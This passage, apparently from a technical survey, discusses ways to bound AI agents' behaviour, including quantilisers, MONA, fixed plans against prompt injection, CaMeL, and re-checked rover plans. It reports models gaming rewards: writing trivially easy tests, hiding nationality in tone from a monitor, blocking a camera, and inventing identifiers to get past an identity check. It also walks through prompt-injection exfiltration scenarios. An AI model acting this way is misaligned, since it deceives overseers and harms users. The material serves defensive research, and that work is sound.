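Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. A robot that makes 10,000 deliveries, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of at least one. The couriers' chance over the same number of trips is about 1%. The risk is greater if the robot quantilises each step separately. Suppose a disaster takes three choices in a row, each of which couriers make 1% of the time, so they make all three once in a million trips. If the robot quantilises whole trips at q = 0.01, the disaster has a probability of at most one in 10,000. If it quantilises each choice, each 1% option can become certain, and so can the disaster. In general, quantilising each choice separately raises the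 cap on how many times more likely the robot is than the couriers to make a given sequence of T choices from 1/q to (1/q)^T. To avoid this, the robot has to rank complete plans, including its responses to whatever happens on the way, which takes much more work.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers tasks where the stated reward leaves out effects that could be very good as well as very bad. Suppose one courier in a million happens to prevent a fire and another happens to start one. On average the couriers do no harm, but a quantiliser might make the second courier's route a hundred times as likely and drop the first's, so the couriers' average no longer limits the damage. Carey proves that only pure imitation has a guarantee in this case. *When to use quantilization* treats this as the realistic case for fully general, autonomous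 tasks, and leaves open whether some narrower tasks meet the quantiliser's assumptions.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple games with faulty rewards. In one, a simulated robot is meant to hop forwards but is rewarded for leaning forwards, so an agent trained on the reward leans over and falls. Carey and a volunteer recorded 3,835 rounds of play, and Carey built the quantilisers by training networks to imitate only the rounds with the highest reward. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser hopped much better than a network that imitated every round. In the other two games, a hill-climbing car and a pinball table, quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Quantilisers beat the agent trained on the reward in all three games.

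Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied, so the experiments don't closely match the theory, perhaps partly because the networks only approximated the distribution in the proof. The networks also acted without searching, so a quantiliser can be a learned policy, with the usual uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

### Penalties for departing from a base policy

Developers of language models already use a related method. When they train a model on a reward, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually the KL divergence between the two. If U(a) is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

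γ(a) × e^(U(a)/β)

Suppose β = 1 and a disastrous answer has a one-in-a-million probability under the original model. If its reward is mistakenly 5 points above that of every other answer, its probability rises by a factor of about 148, to roughly one in 6,700. This is close to what a quantiliser with q = 0.01 allows. If the mistake is 20 points, the model gives the disastrous answer 99.8% of the time. The penalty protects about as well as the quantiliser when errors in the reward are small compared with β, but the quantiliser's cap holds however large the error is.

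A cruder version scores each plan by its reward minus a penalty for being unusual, and always takes the highest-scoring plan. Carey shows that the possible loss has no limit, because the agent can settle on a single plan with any amount of hidden harm. For example, if the base distribution makes a million routes equally likely, they all get the same penalty, and the agent picks the route it would have picked without the penalty.

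Farquhar and colleagues add that the distance between two policies is not directly related to how dangerous the difference is. A small change in wording may matter more than a large one. They also think it is hard to choose the strength of the penalty, or the value of q, when nobody can tell whether the agent is misbehaving.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues propose a different limit, which they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It applies to training, so the finished agent may or may not search when it acts. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to increase the total reward from that step to the end of the task:

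r(s_i, a_i) + r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

MONA adjusts it to increase only

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another AI system, but must not base the forecast on what actually happened after the action.

The approval term serves the same purpose as the value estimate V, but comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from past results. Under MONA, the delivery robot's reward for arriving early is never credited to its earlier push on the fire door, so it learns to push the door only if the overseer thought that was a good idea. This should also make the agent's strategies easier to predict, because training favours only those that made sense to the overseer in advance.

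The MONA paper tests this in three environments where an agent can earn undeserved reward by preparing for it at an earlier step. It uses the same rewards for ordinary training and for MONA.

In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too easy. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that almost any program would pass, and its reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that it had something to learn.)

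In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubts, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. Changing only the nationality in the applications greatly reduced this model's score but not the MONA model's, which was about as high as possible without using nationality.

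In the third, a simulated agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole, and the task ended when a camera detected a block going in. The agent earned 1 point for each block and lost 0.01 for each step, so blocking the camera and pushing in both blocks was worth up to 100 extra steps. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, while agents trained with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

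The source of approval mattered as much as the horizon. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each rewritten application. The model again learned to signal nationality, even though they still trained it one step at a time. This fits their proof about value estimates, since approval that tracks actual results brings back long-range optimisation.

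Two other findings complicate the evidence. The researchers once accidentally rewarded the loan model for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed, probably because the model already tended not to mention it. They also abandoned an environment with repeated auctions, where they had expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried colluding but didn't settle on it, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

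MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step cheating, but does not bound what the agent does. The agent can still cheat within one step, for instance by writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players thought was a blunder until it helped win the game. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating.

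### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami proposes that regulators limit the number of actions an agent may take before a person intervenes, to guard against human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Developers would submit a list of the actions the agent can take, the maximum number it can take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Once there was enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions were safe, the regulator could allow sequences of T. The limit could count only actions that affect the outside world, not internal reasoning.

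Like a shield, this limit applies however the agent chooses its actions. It also doesn't require a description of the state of the world, which Osogami considers impractical to give for catastrophes whose causes nobody can list. He acknowledges that he has no solution for separate agents that happen to contribute to the same harmful result, and that ensuring an agent stops at its limit is an open problem.

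The step from T − 1 to T is the weak point. In the earlier example, a robot needed 20 correct choices in a row to carry a confidential parcel out of the building. Every 19-step trial starting from the mail room would end with the parcel still inside. A limit of 19 steps would prevent the loss only if the person who then took over noticed that the robot was one step from the exit.

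## Language-model agents held to a fixed plan or workflow

Developers also limit language-model agents by fixing their steps before work starts. These agents consist of a language model and a set of tools, such as programs that search files, send email or run code. Usually, the model receives the result of each tool call and then chooses the next one. Developers can instead write the steps themselves, or have the model write a plan that it must then follow.

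### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, prewritten code determines when the system calls the model and each tool, whereas in an agent the model directs its own steps.

For example, a company could use a workflow to answer customers' emails. A model sorts each email as a refund request, a technical fault or a general question, and the program passes it to the prompt for that category. A tester can try all three routes, whereas an agent that makes ten calls, choosing from ten tools each time, could make them in 10^10 different sequences. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable and consistent. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted, but warns that their errors can compound.

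A workflow like this resembles the plan library of a BDI agent. The developers wrote the plans, and the model picks one and fills in the details. An observer can predict the order of the steps but not the text the model writes in each. For example, a reply to a customer might still promise a refund the company doesn't owe.

Some of the systems that Anthropic calls workflows leave more to the model. In one pattern, a central model divides each task into subtasks and hands them to other models. Anthropic suggests this for software changes, where nobody can predict which files will need editing. The developers fix the division of labour but not the steps, so an inspector told that a system is a workflow still has to check what its code determines.

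Spring AI's *Building Effective Agents*, part of the documentation for a programming framework, adopts the same distinction, as does a later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, make a similar distinction for safety checks, based on whether a finite graph of the system's steps exists before the system runs. They report that most deployed agents have no such graph, because they generate their plans as they go.

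### What outside text can still change

Unlike the delivery robot's table, language-model agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in an email or web page as if they came from the user. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the model receives the user's request and the outside text as a single stream. Nobody knows a reliable way to make it follow the request and ignore instructions in the outside text. Someone who knows exactly what the user asked for may therefore fail to predict what the agent does next.

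Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker can edit. The attacker can add a line telling the assistant to delete every file, and if the assistant chooses each step as it goes, it may do so.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees against prompt injection. They propose designs that give up some of the agent's generality. In these designs, untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once the agent has read it.

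The strictest of these designs is the action selector. Developers write a list of actions, the model matches the user's request to one of them, and the model never receives the results. A customer-service assistant might only be able to show a link to the last order or open the password or payment settings. An inspector can read the whole list, as with the eight-row table.

Text in the results never reaches the model, so it cannot affect the model's choice. The user's message can still affect that choice, and it may include malicious text that the user copied from a website. To send Bob his document, the assistant would need a ready-made command for sending whatever someone requested at a meeting. If that command copied the address from the notes, the attacker could still change where the document went. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that the design shifts most of the work to whoever writes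 the commands.

In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes a list of tool calls after reading the request but before reading anything else. For Bob's document, the plan might be:

1. Read the notes from the last meeting.
2. Find the document's name and Bob's address in them.
3. Fetch the document with that name.
4. Email it to that address.

The attacker's instruction to delete every file now has no effect, because the plan has no step for deleting files. But the attacker can replace the document's name with "salaries" and Bob's address with their own. The assistant then takes the four planned steps and sends the salary file to the attacker. Someone who had read the plan would have predicted all four steps, but not which file would be sent or who would receive it.

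The attacker's influence depends on how many of the plan's values come from outside text. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule "to my boss John Doe". The plan reads the calendar and emails the schedule to John Doe's address, which the attacker cannot change. A malicious calendar entry can still alter the body of the email in any way.

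How well a fixed plan limits prompt injection also depends on how general its steps are. Even if a plan only lets an assistant find and move files, an injection could make it look for sensitive files and copy them to a public drive. Developers can reduce this risk by restricting what the model may return. To collect a month's invoices, for instance, they can have a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect the answer for any other file.

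Fixing the plan early makes some tasks harder. An agent that answers questions from a database can write a query, but it can't decide to write another after seeing the result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to matter less for an email assistant, whose order of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. Its plans still need some flexibility. For example, telling regular collaborators about a holiday requires a loop, because the number of emails isn't known beforehand.

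### Permissions on data in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, combines a plan of this kind with permissions on data. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but no outside text, and it writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A "quarantined" model reads the outside text and has no tools. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

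```
notes    = read_notes("last meeting")
name     = quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The two models alone would not stop the attacker, because the quarantined model takes the name and address from the altered notes. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which gives each value labels called capabilities that record such things as its source and who may read it. Since other people can edit the notes, the interpreter treats the name and address as untrusted too. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy.

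Suppose the policy allows the assistant to email a document only to people who already have permission to read it. Bob has permission, so the email goes out if nobody has tampered with the notes. If the attacker has put in their own address, the check fails, and the interpreter can block the call or ask the user. If the attacker changes only the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, the check succeeds and Bob gets the wrong document, although nobody receives data they weren't allowed to see.

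Willison prefers this to defences that use another model to detect attacks. If a filter catches 99% of attack messages, an attacker who sends 1,000 different ones should expect about ten to get through. Experiments give this concern some support. *CapLite* (2026) tested small language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted attacks, and reports that 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) succeeded against a defence that repeats the user's prompt. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting their methods.

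CaMeL's guarantee depends on the quality of its policies, which someone has to write and maintain. If the policies are strict, the interpreter will often prompt the user for approval, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them. CaMeL's developers acknowledge both problems and say that they have not fully solved prompt injection.

### Holding the model to its plan

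A plan doesn't bound an agent unless some other software enforces it. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice asks her assistant to summarise an email. The plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary, so it sends nothing to anyone else. But the model that writes the summary can also fetch web pages, and the email contains an instruction to open an address on an attacker's website with the account number added to the end. If the model follows this instruction, the attacker gets the number, even though the plan didn't include opening a web page.

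A monitor can prevent this by withdrawing the web tool when the assistant reads the email. Dongol calls this a fence and shows that its timing matters. Suppose an assistant reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, and can send messages throughout. If the monitor withdraws the sending tool after both reads, an injected instruction can make the assistant send the secret before then. If it withdraws the tool between the two reads, the secret is safe, but the assistant may already have sent out private data left in its memory from earlier work. The monitor has to withdraw the tool no later than the first untrusted read.

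Dongol defines what the fence guarantees by comparing the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the imaginary one. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who writes "send your calendar" gets it, but this doesn't count as a leak because they could have got it by asking for a meeting. If the attacker also gets a password reset code, that is a leak, because the imaginary agent would never send one.

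Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof holds whichever outside text the model treats as instructions. It assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that neither the secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model follows an injection. It covers only attackers who see the content and order of messages but not their exact timing.

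A fence that removes an assistant's sending tool when it reads an email also stops it from replying to that email. Developers could have Alice approve each message instead. But if her approval covers any one message, an injected call can use it to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted. If she has to approve the exact text, the attacker can't send anything else. Even then, an attacker who can measure when the reply is sent may learn something, because the injected call sends it slightly early if the private data happens to be identical to the approved text.

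These bounds apply only to leaks and don't show that the assistant is useful, since even a monitor that refuses every call satisfies the definition. Dongol also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no plan before they read outside text and so there is no imaginary agent to compare them with.

### Plans fixed before release and plans fixed for one request

CaMeL's privileged model writes a new program for each request, and it may reason in text first, which can amount to a search. The agent as a whole is therefore a planner, even though it follows the finished program as strictly as the delivery robot follows its table. Because the program isn't stored before the agent goes into use, a rule that allowed only reactive plans learned beforehand would exclude CaMeL. The rule would permit a workflow whose steps developers had written in code.

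Freezing the plan gives people something definite to inspect before the agent acts, but it doesn't make it easier to predict what the plan will be. The model learned how to write plans, so its new plans may resemble those in its training data. This is Millidge's forecast again, and it is just as uncertain for unfamiliar requests.

| What is fixed | When | What an inspector can check before release | What outside text can still change |
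|---|---|---|---|
| List of actions | before release | every action | data that the chosen action uses |
| Workflow with steps in code | before release | every permitted order of steps | text the model writes, and its choice of branch |
| Plan for one request | after the request arrives | the tools, but not the plan | values passed to the planned steps |
| Plan for one request, with permissions | plan after the request, policies before release | the tools and policies | values that the policies allow |

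A developer who proves something about a workflow can rely on that proof for all later requests, as long as the workflow and the tools don't change. With plan-then-execute, each new plan needs its own check. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that automatically checks the plan against security rules, then runs it in a separate environment without letting anything alter it. For the program about Bob's document, a checker can confirm that the assistant will send at most one email and delete nothing, but not who will receive the email, because the assistant gets the address only when it reads the notes.

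Freezing a plan protects it from outside text but not from the planner's own mistakes. If a user asks the assistant to clear out old drafts and the model writes a program that deletes all the user's documents, the interpreter will run the program unless a policy forbids it. Dongol's proofs likewise do not cover whether the planner wrote a correct plan.

A frozen plan can also fail when something unexpected happens. If no file matches the name in the notes, the assistant can follow a branch the model included for this case, stop, or make a new plan. A new plan may be more useful, but if the planner reads the notes to write it, the attacker can influence the steps as well as the values. To keep the original protection, the planner would have to work only from the request and a trusted error message.

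### Checking plans before they run

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on how to set safety rules for language-model agents, check plans against those rules and enforce them. They found that existing methods can handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, as in customer service or household robotics, but not the 50 to more than 500 actions that software engineering and web tasks can take. The number of possible states can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so even a model checker may have too many to examine.

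A workflow with a fixed graph is much easier to check. AgentProof, one of the systems in the review, checks graphs of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. Its developers tested it on 18 workflows and found that 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. The sample is small, but it shows that a fixed workflow can still contain mistakes. Because the steps were set in advance, AgentProof could find these mistakes without running the workflows.

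AgentProof's method doesn't work for an agent that decides each step after seeing the result of the last, because there is no graph to check in advance. A plan written for one request doesn't exist before release either, but it is complete before it runs. Dantas and colleagues suggest that developers could verify a set of plan templates in advance, so that a checker would only have to confirm that each new plan fitted one of them. This would bring the agent closer to having a plan library, but requests that fitted no template would leave the same kind of gap as a missing row in a table.

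Any such check needs a formal statement of the task or safety rule, and language models often make mistakes writing one. Dantas and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translated planning problems into the standard language for automated planners. Its translations were grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best of the models given extra training got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a checker can't detect this kind of error by itself. If the user meant "never email salary data" and the formal rule covers only files called "salaries", the checker will approve a plan that emails salary data in a file called "pay".

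For agents with no fixed plan, developers can check each action just before it happens. In a study of two open-weight models handling customer transactions, monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When a monitor blocked one route, the agents often invented customer identifiers to try to get past the identity check. Nobody has replicated these figures, and Dantas and colleagues rate their certainty as very low, as they do for seven of the nine main claims in their review. (The review may also have missed relevant work, since a later search found 11 suitable studies that it had left out.)

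The poor results may depend on what happens after a monitor rejects an action. A system called Agent-C steers the model to a permitted tool call instead of only blocking the forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and measured task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Even so, most monitors of this kind look only one or a few actions ahead. An assistant might read a confidential file, summarise it, save the summary in a shared folder and email a link to the folder. A monitor that checks each action separately may allow all four, but someone who read the whole plan before it ran might notice the leak.

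## Rovers that change their plans and check them again

A company can rewrite a failing customer-service workflow and check the new version before release, but a robot on another planet may have to change its own plan when a part breaks and its engineers are too far away to help in time. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon, then at the US Naval Research Laboratory, asked how a robot could learn while in use and still stay within limits that people had proved beforehand.

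Her title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. Gordon considers the law too general to program directly and works with narrower properties such as "never delete a user's file". Her agents start with reactive plans that have passed model checking. Each time an agent learns a change, either a theorem guarantees that the change is safe or the agents check the plan again. If the check fails, they try a different change or repair the plan.

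### Two rovers and a lander

In Gordon's example, a far rover collects samples and hands them to a second rover, the carrier, which takes them to a lander. Each rover's plan is a finite-state automaton, which consists of a small set of states, the actions allowed in each state, and the conditions for moving from one state to another.

| Agent | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Far rover | collecting, delivering | collect, deliver |
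| Carrier | receiving, delivering | receive, deliver |
| Lander | transmitting, pausing, receiving | transmit, pause, receive |

At every step, each agent picks an action that its state allows, observes what the others did, and moves to its next state. For example, the far rover might be in its collecting state, the carrier in its receiving state and the lander in its transmitting state. If the far rover delivers while the carrier receives and the lander transmits, both rovers move to their delivering states and the lander moves to its receiving state. On the next step, the carrier delivers and the lander receives.

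The plans leave some choices open. In its transmitting state, for instance, the lander may transmit or pause. A plan therefore permits a set of runs, and Gordon wants every run of the three plans together to have two properties:

- The carrier never delivers while the lander is transmitting.
- If the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

The three plans have only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combined states, but Gordon doubts that most readers could tell by looking at the plans whether both properties hold. She confirmed with a model checker that they do. The result covers the agents' actions and assumes that the agents observe one another correctly, so it doesn't show that any sample reaches the lander intact.

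### Changes that only remove behaviour

The model checker has shown that R, the runs a plan permits, is contained in B, the runs that have the required property. If an agent deletes a transition between states, or narrows the condition for taking it, every run that remains was already possible. The new set of runs R′ therefore satisfies

R′ ⊆ R ⊆ B

and the property still holds. Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its allowed actions. Both properties survive, and nobody has to check anything.

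The second property also still holds, even if the deleted transition was on the way from a delivery to the lander receiving. Each remaining run is one of the old runs, and in all of those a delivery is eventually followed by the lander receiving.

The argument covers only infinite runs. If a deletion left the agents with no permitted next step, the interrupted run would not be in R′, so it would not count as a violation even though the lander never received the samples. Gordon assumes that the learner always leaves a next state, whatever the other agents do. She adds that the learner must check that the plan still permits some run, since a plan that permits none satisfies every property but is useless.

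If a change adds a transition or widens the condition on an existing one, R is contained in R′, and some of the new runs may lie outside B. If the lander learned to transmit in its receiving state, it could transmit while the carrier was delivering, which would break the first property.

An agent can learn by deletion only where its plan leaves it a choice. Each row of the delivery robot's eight-row table gives a single move, so changing a row means replacing its move. To let the robot learn by deletion, a designer has to start with a looser plan, such as one that allows all four moves in each of the four rows without an obstacle. She checks that plan once, and the robot can then narrow it to any of the 256 tables in which it waits for obstacles. It can also restore a move it deleted, because every run is still a run of the original plan. But it can't learn any behaviour that the original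 plan didn't allow.

### Changes that preserve "never" but not "eventually"

An agent can also move a condition from one transition to another, so that the same action leads to a different next state. Gordon proves that this preserves every "never" property of a single plan if the condition moves to a transition that already exists, or to a loop that keeps the agent in its current state. In both cases, no action or state becomes newly reachable.

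"Eventually" properties can fail, however, because the change may create an endless loop. Gordon's counterexample uses letters for actions, but a rover can illustrate it. The rover sets out and enters a state where it can wait or collect a sample. Waiting keeps it in that state, while collecting takes it to another, from which it goes on to deliver. The required property is that collecting is eventually followed by delivering. If the rover changes its plan so that collecting also keeps it in the same state, it can collect samples forever without delivering, even though it takes no action that it couldn't take before.

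The guarantee for "never" properties also fails when several agents change their own plans separately. Normally, if the lander transmits while the carrier receives, the lander then moves to its receiving state. Suppose it changes its plan to stay in its transmitting state instead. This adds no new actions to the lander's plan considered alone. But if the far rover delivers on that same step, the carrier moves to its delivering state, and on the next step it can deliver while the lander transmits, which the first property rules out.

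| Change | "Never", one plan | "Eventually", one plan | Either property, plans changed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or narrow a transition | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Move a condition to an existing transition or a loop | preserved | may fail | may fail |
| Add or widen a transition, or move a condition to a new one | may fail | may fail | may fail |

An engineer who wants several robots to learn independently can therefore rely on the theorems only when the robots give up options. For any other change, someone has to check the combined plan.

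### Re-checking only what changed

In Gordon's scheme, the agent with the most computing power (the lander, in her example) does this checking. The agents may be waiting for the result, so she developed ways to avoid starting each check from scratch.

One method starts from the combined states that the change affects, follows the altered transition first, and searches onwards from there. It can skip what comes before the change because the earlier check already covered it. This works for forward-looking properties, including both of hers, but would not work for a property such as "every delivery is preceded by a collection".

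A faster check is possible when an agent widens a transition in a single plan. For a "never" property, the agent only has to test the added action. If the transition used to require "pause" and now accepts "pause or receive", the agent checks whether "receive" is forbidden.

For an "eventually" property, the quick test is more cautious. If the transition used to require "receive" and now also accepts "pause", the test rejects the change because an earlier delivery may have depended on that "receive". It does so even if the lander would have received later anyway. The test also rejects any added action that would itself require a response.

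Gordon timed these methods on randomly generated plans for three agents, with 25 or 45 states per agent and 12 combined actions. At the larger size, the combined plan is a table with about 1.1 million entries (45³ × 12). The times below are averages over 30 runs at that size and exclude the time to rebuild the combined plan.

| Change | Property | Method | Full check | Shortened check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
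| Any single change | never | search from the change | 0.21 s | 0.0005 s |
| Any single change | eventually | search from the change | 0.18 s | 0.09 s |
| Widening | never | quick test | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s |
| Widening | eventually | search from the change | 2,870 s | 2,424 s |
| Widening | eventually | quick test | 2,870 s | 0.000006 s |

Gordon's best-known figure, a speed-up of about half a billion times, comes from the last row. A big reason for it is that the full check took 48 minutes, because it looked for every violation and found an average of more than 12,500 per run. The quick test gives only a single verdict. In the experiments where the change caused no violations, rebuilding the combined plan and checking it in full took about 0.8 seconds. The quick test would be roughly 100,000 times faster than that, which is still fast enough for a robot that has to react within a second.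 In the fourth row, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

The quick test for "eventually" properties also gave many false alarms. A third of its verdicts were wrong for the smaller plans and half for the larger ones, and every wrong verdict rejected a safe change. These mistakes can make the agent give up useful changes, but they can't make it violate the property. Gordon argues that an agent can run the quick test on many possible changes and find one that passes in less time than a full check of one change would take.

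Gordon's experiments used artificial plans. She removed the forbidden actions or, for "eventually" properties, the actions that would require a response, so that each plan had the required property at the start. A working rover's plan would contain such actions from the beginning. She also applied one change at a time and left the repair of failed plans to later work. Her method doesn't handle properties with deadlines, so the second property would hold even if the lander received the samples ten years later. It also doesn't handle plans with probabilities.

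The number of agents is a harder limit. Ten agents with 45 states each have about 3 × 10^16 combined states, too many to store in a table. In the worst case, the search from the changed states visits as many combined states as a full check would. The quick tests avoid this search, but they apply only if all the agents share one plan.

The scheme also depends on the checker. The agents must wait for its result before using a new plan, and learning must not alter the checker or the list of properties.

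### Rules learned from a planner

Gordon's agents find new plans by evolution, making random changes and keeping those that work well. A robot can also get new reactive plans from a planner. *On Becoming Reactive* (Blythe and Mitchell, 1989) describes Theo-Agent, which starts by planning its way through new problems and ends up reacting directly to its surroundings.

Theo-Agent follows a stored rule when one fits the situation. Otherwise it calls its planner, then uses explanation-based learning to turn the result into a new rule. The rule includes only the features of the situation that the planner's conclusion depended on, so it applies to many similar situations. As the rules accumulate, the agent calls the planner less often. Mitchell (1990), in *Becoming Increasingly Reactive*, reports that the routine reaction time of a simple mobile robot fell from minutes to under a second.

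Blythe and Mitchell say that the rules lead to decisions "equivalent" to those the agent would make if it called the planner again each time. Replacing the planner with the rules therefore changes little apart from speed. Suppose a delivery robot's planner discovers the shortcut through the fire door. The robot might store the rule "if a fire door is ahead and the destination is on the other side, push it". On later deliveries, it would push any fire door that fit the rule without searching for a plan. An inspector could confirm that the robot only looked up rules without learning where those rules came from.

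She can at least read the new rule before the robot uses it. Whether she needs to depends on what she approved earlier. If she approved a robot that stops whenever no rule fits, a new rule adds behaviour, and her earlier proof no longer covers the robot. If she approved the rules and the planner together, for every action the planner might choose, then storing one of its choices as a rule only narrows what the robot can do, and by Gordon's argument the proof still holds. This assumes that the planner could have chosen the same action wherever the rule applies, which may not be true if the rule is too general.

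Stored rules can also outlast the reasons for them. If an engineer later forbids the planner to use fire doors, the robot will keep pushing them until someone finds and deletes the rule. An agent that turns plans into rules therefore needs a record of the assumptions behind each rule, so that it can withdraw the rule when an assumption changes.

Blythe and Mitchell tested Theo-Agent on a simulated blocks-world robot, a simulated thermostat and a working mobile robot. They note that the agent sometimes can't make a plan guaranteed to work, because it can observe only part of its world. A rule it learns in such a case may repeat a guess that happened to succeed.

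### What regulators approve in advance

Regulators have a similar problem with products that change after approval. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a predetermined change control plan describing future changes to the device's AI software. The FDA authorises these changes as part of the original marketing application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The agency published final guidance on such plans in December 2024 and a later version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

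The plan has three parts: the intended modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). A change covered by the plan needs no new marketing application, and the guidance explains when other changes still do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is a set of recommendations, and Knobbe Martens, another law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

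Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in lung scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from new hospitals and release the new version if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. By approving the plan, the FDA would approve a rule for changing the software without knowing what the next version will be, much as Gordon's theorems can be used to approve a type of change before any agent makes it.

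The company's evidence is weaker, though, because a test set contains only some of the scans that the software will process, whereas Gordon's theorem about deletion covers every run of the new plan. Retraining a network also rarely just removes behaviour, since adjusting one weight can change the response to many inputs at once, improving some and worsening others. The company's procedure is therefore closer to Gordon's re-checking than to her list of safe changes, but it relies on tests instead of proof.

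Europe's rules for AI in aviation are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, open for comment until August. EASA (2026) describes the draft as extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that work with no person present.

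Concept papers are not binding. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the draft's opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and aims instead to keep the uncertainty within managed limits. Developers do this partly by declaring the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

EASA set out its approach again in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. It asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared conditions, control over which version is in use, and monitoring after release for worsening performance and changes in the incoming data. It also warns that systems may be sensitive to model updates. The paper does not address whether a system may keep training itself in flight. If it did, someone would have to check after every update whether the old evidence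 still applied. Gordon's agents can sometimes do this check in microseconds, but only because their plans are small tables and the properties are exact.

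## Language-model agents that write and store new skills

Like Gordon's rovers, some language-model agents change their own plans while in use. But these agents write their plans as programs or pages of instructions, usually with no formal statement of what the plan must never do. Developers call the stored plans skills, and an agent that saves them extends its own plan library.

### How Voyager builds its library

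An early example plays the video game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, told OpenAI's model GPT-4 to discover as many different things as possible, then had it repeat four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the agent's inventory, surroundings and past results, and proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel.
2. It writes a program for the task and runs it in the game. If the program fails, GPT-4 reads the error (for example, that the agent needs two more planks) and revises it.
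3. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another task.
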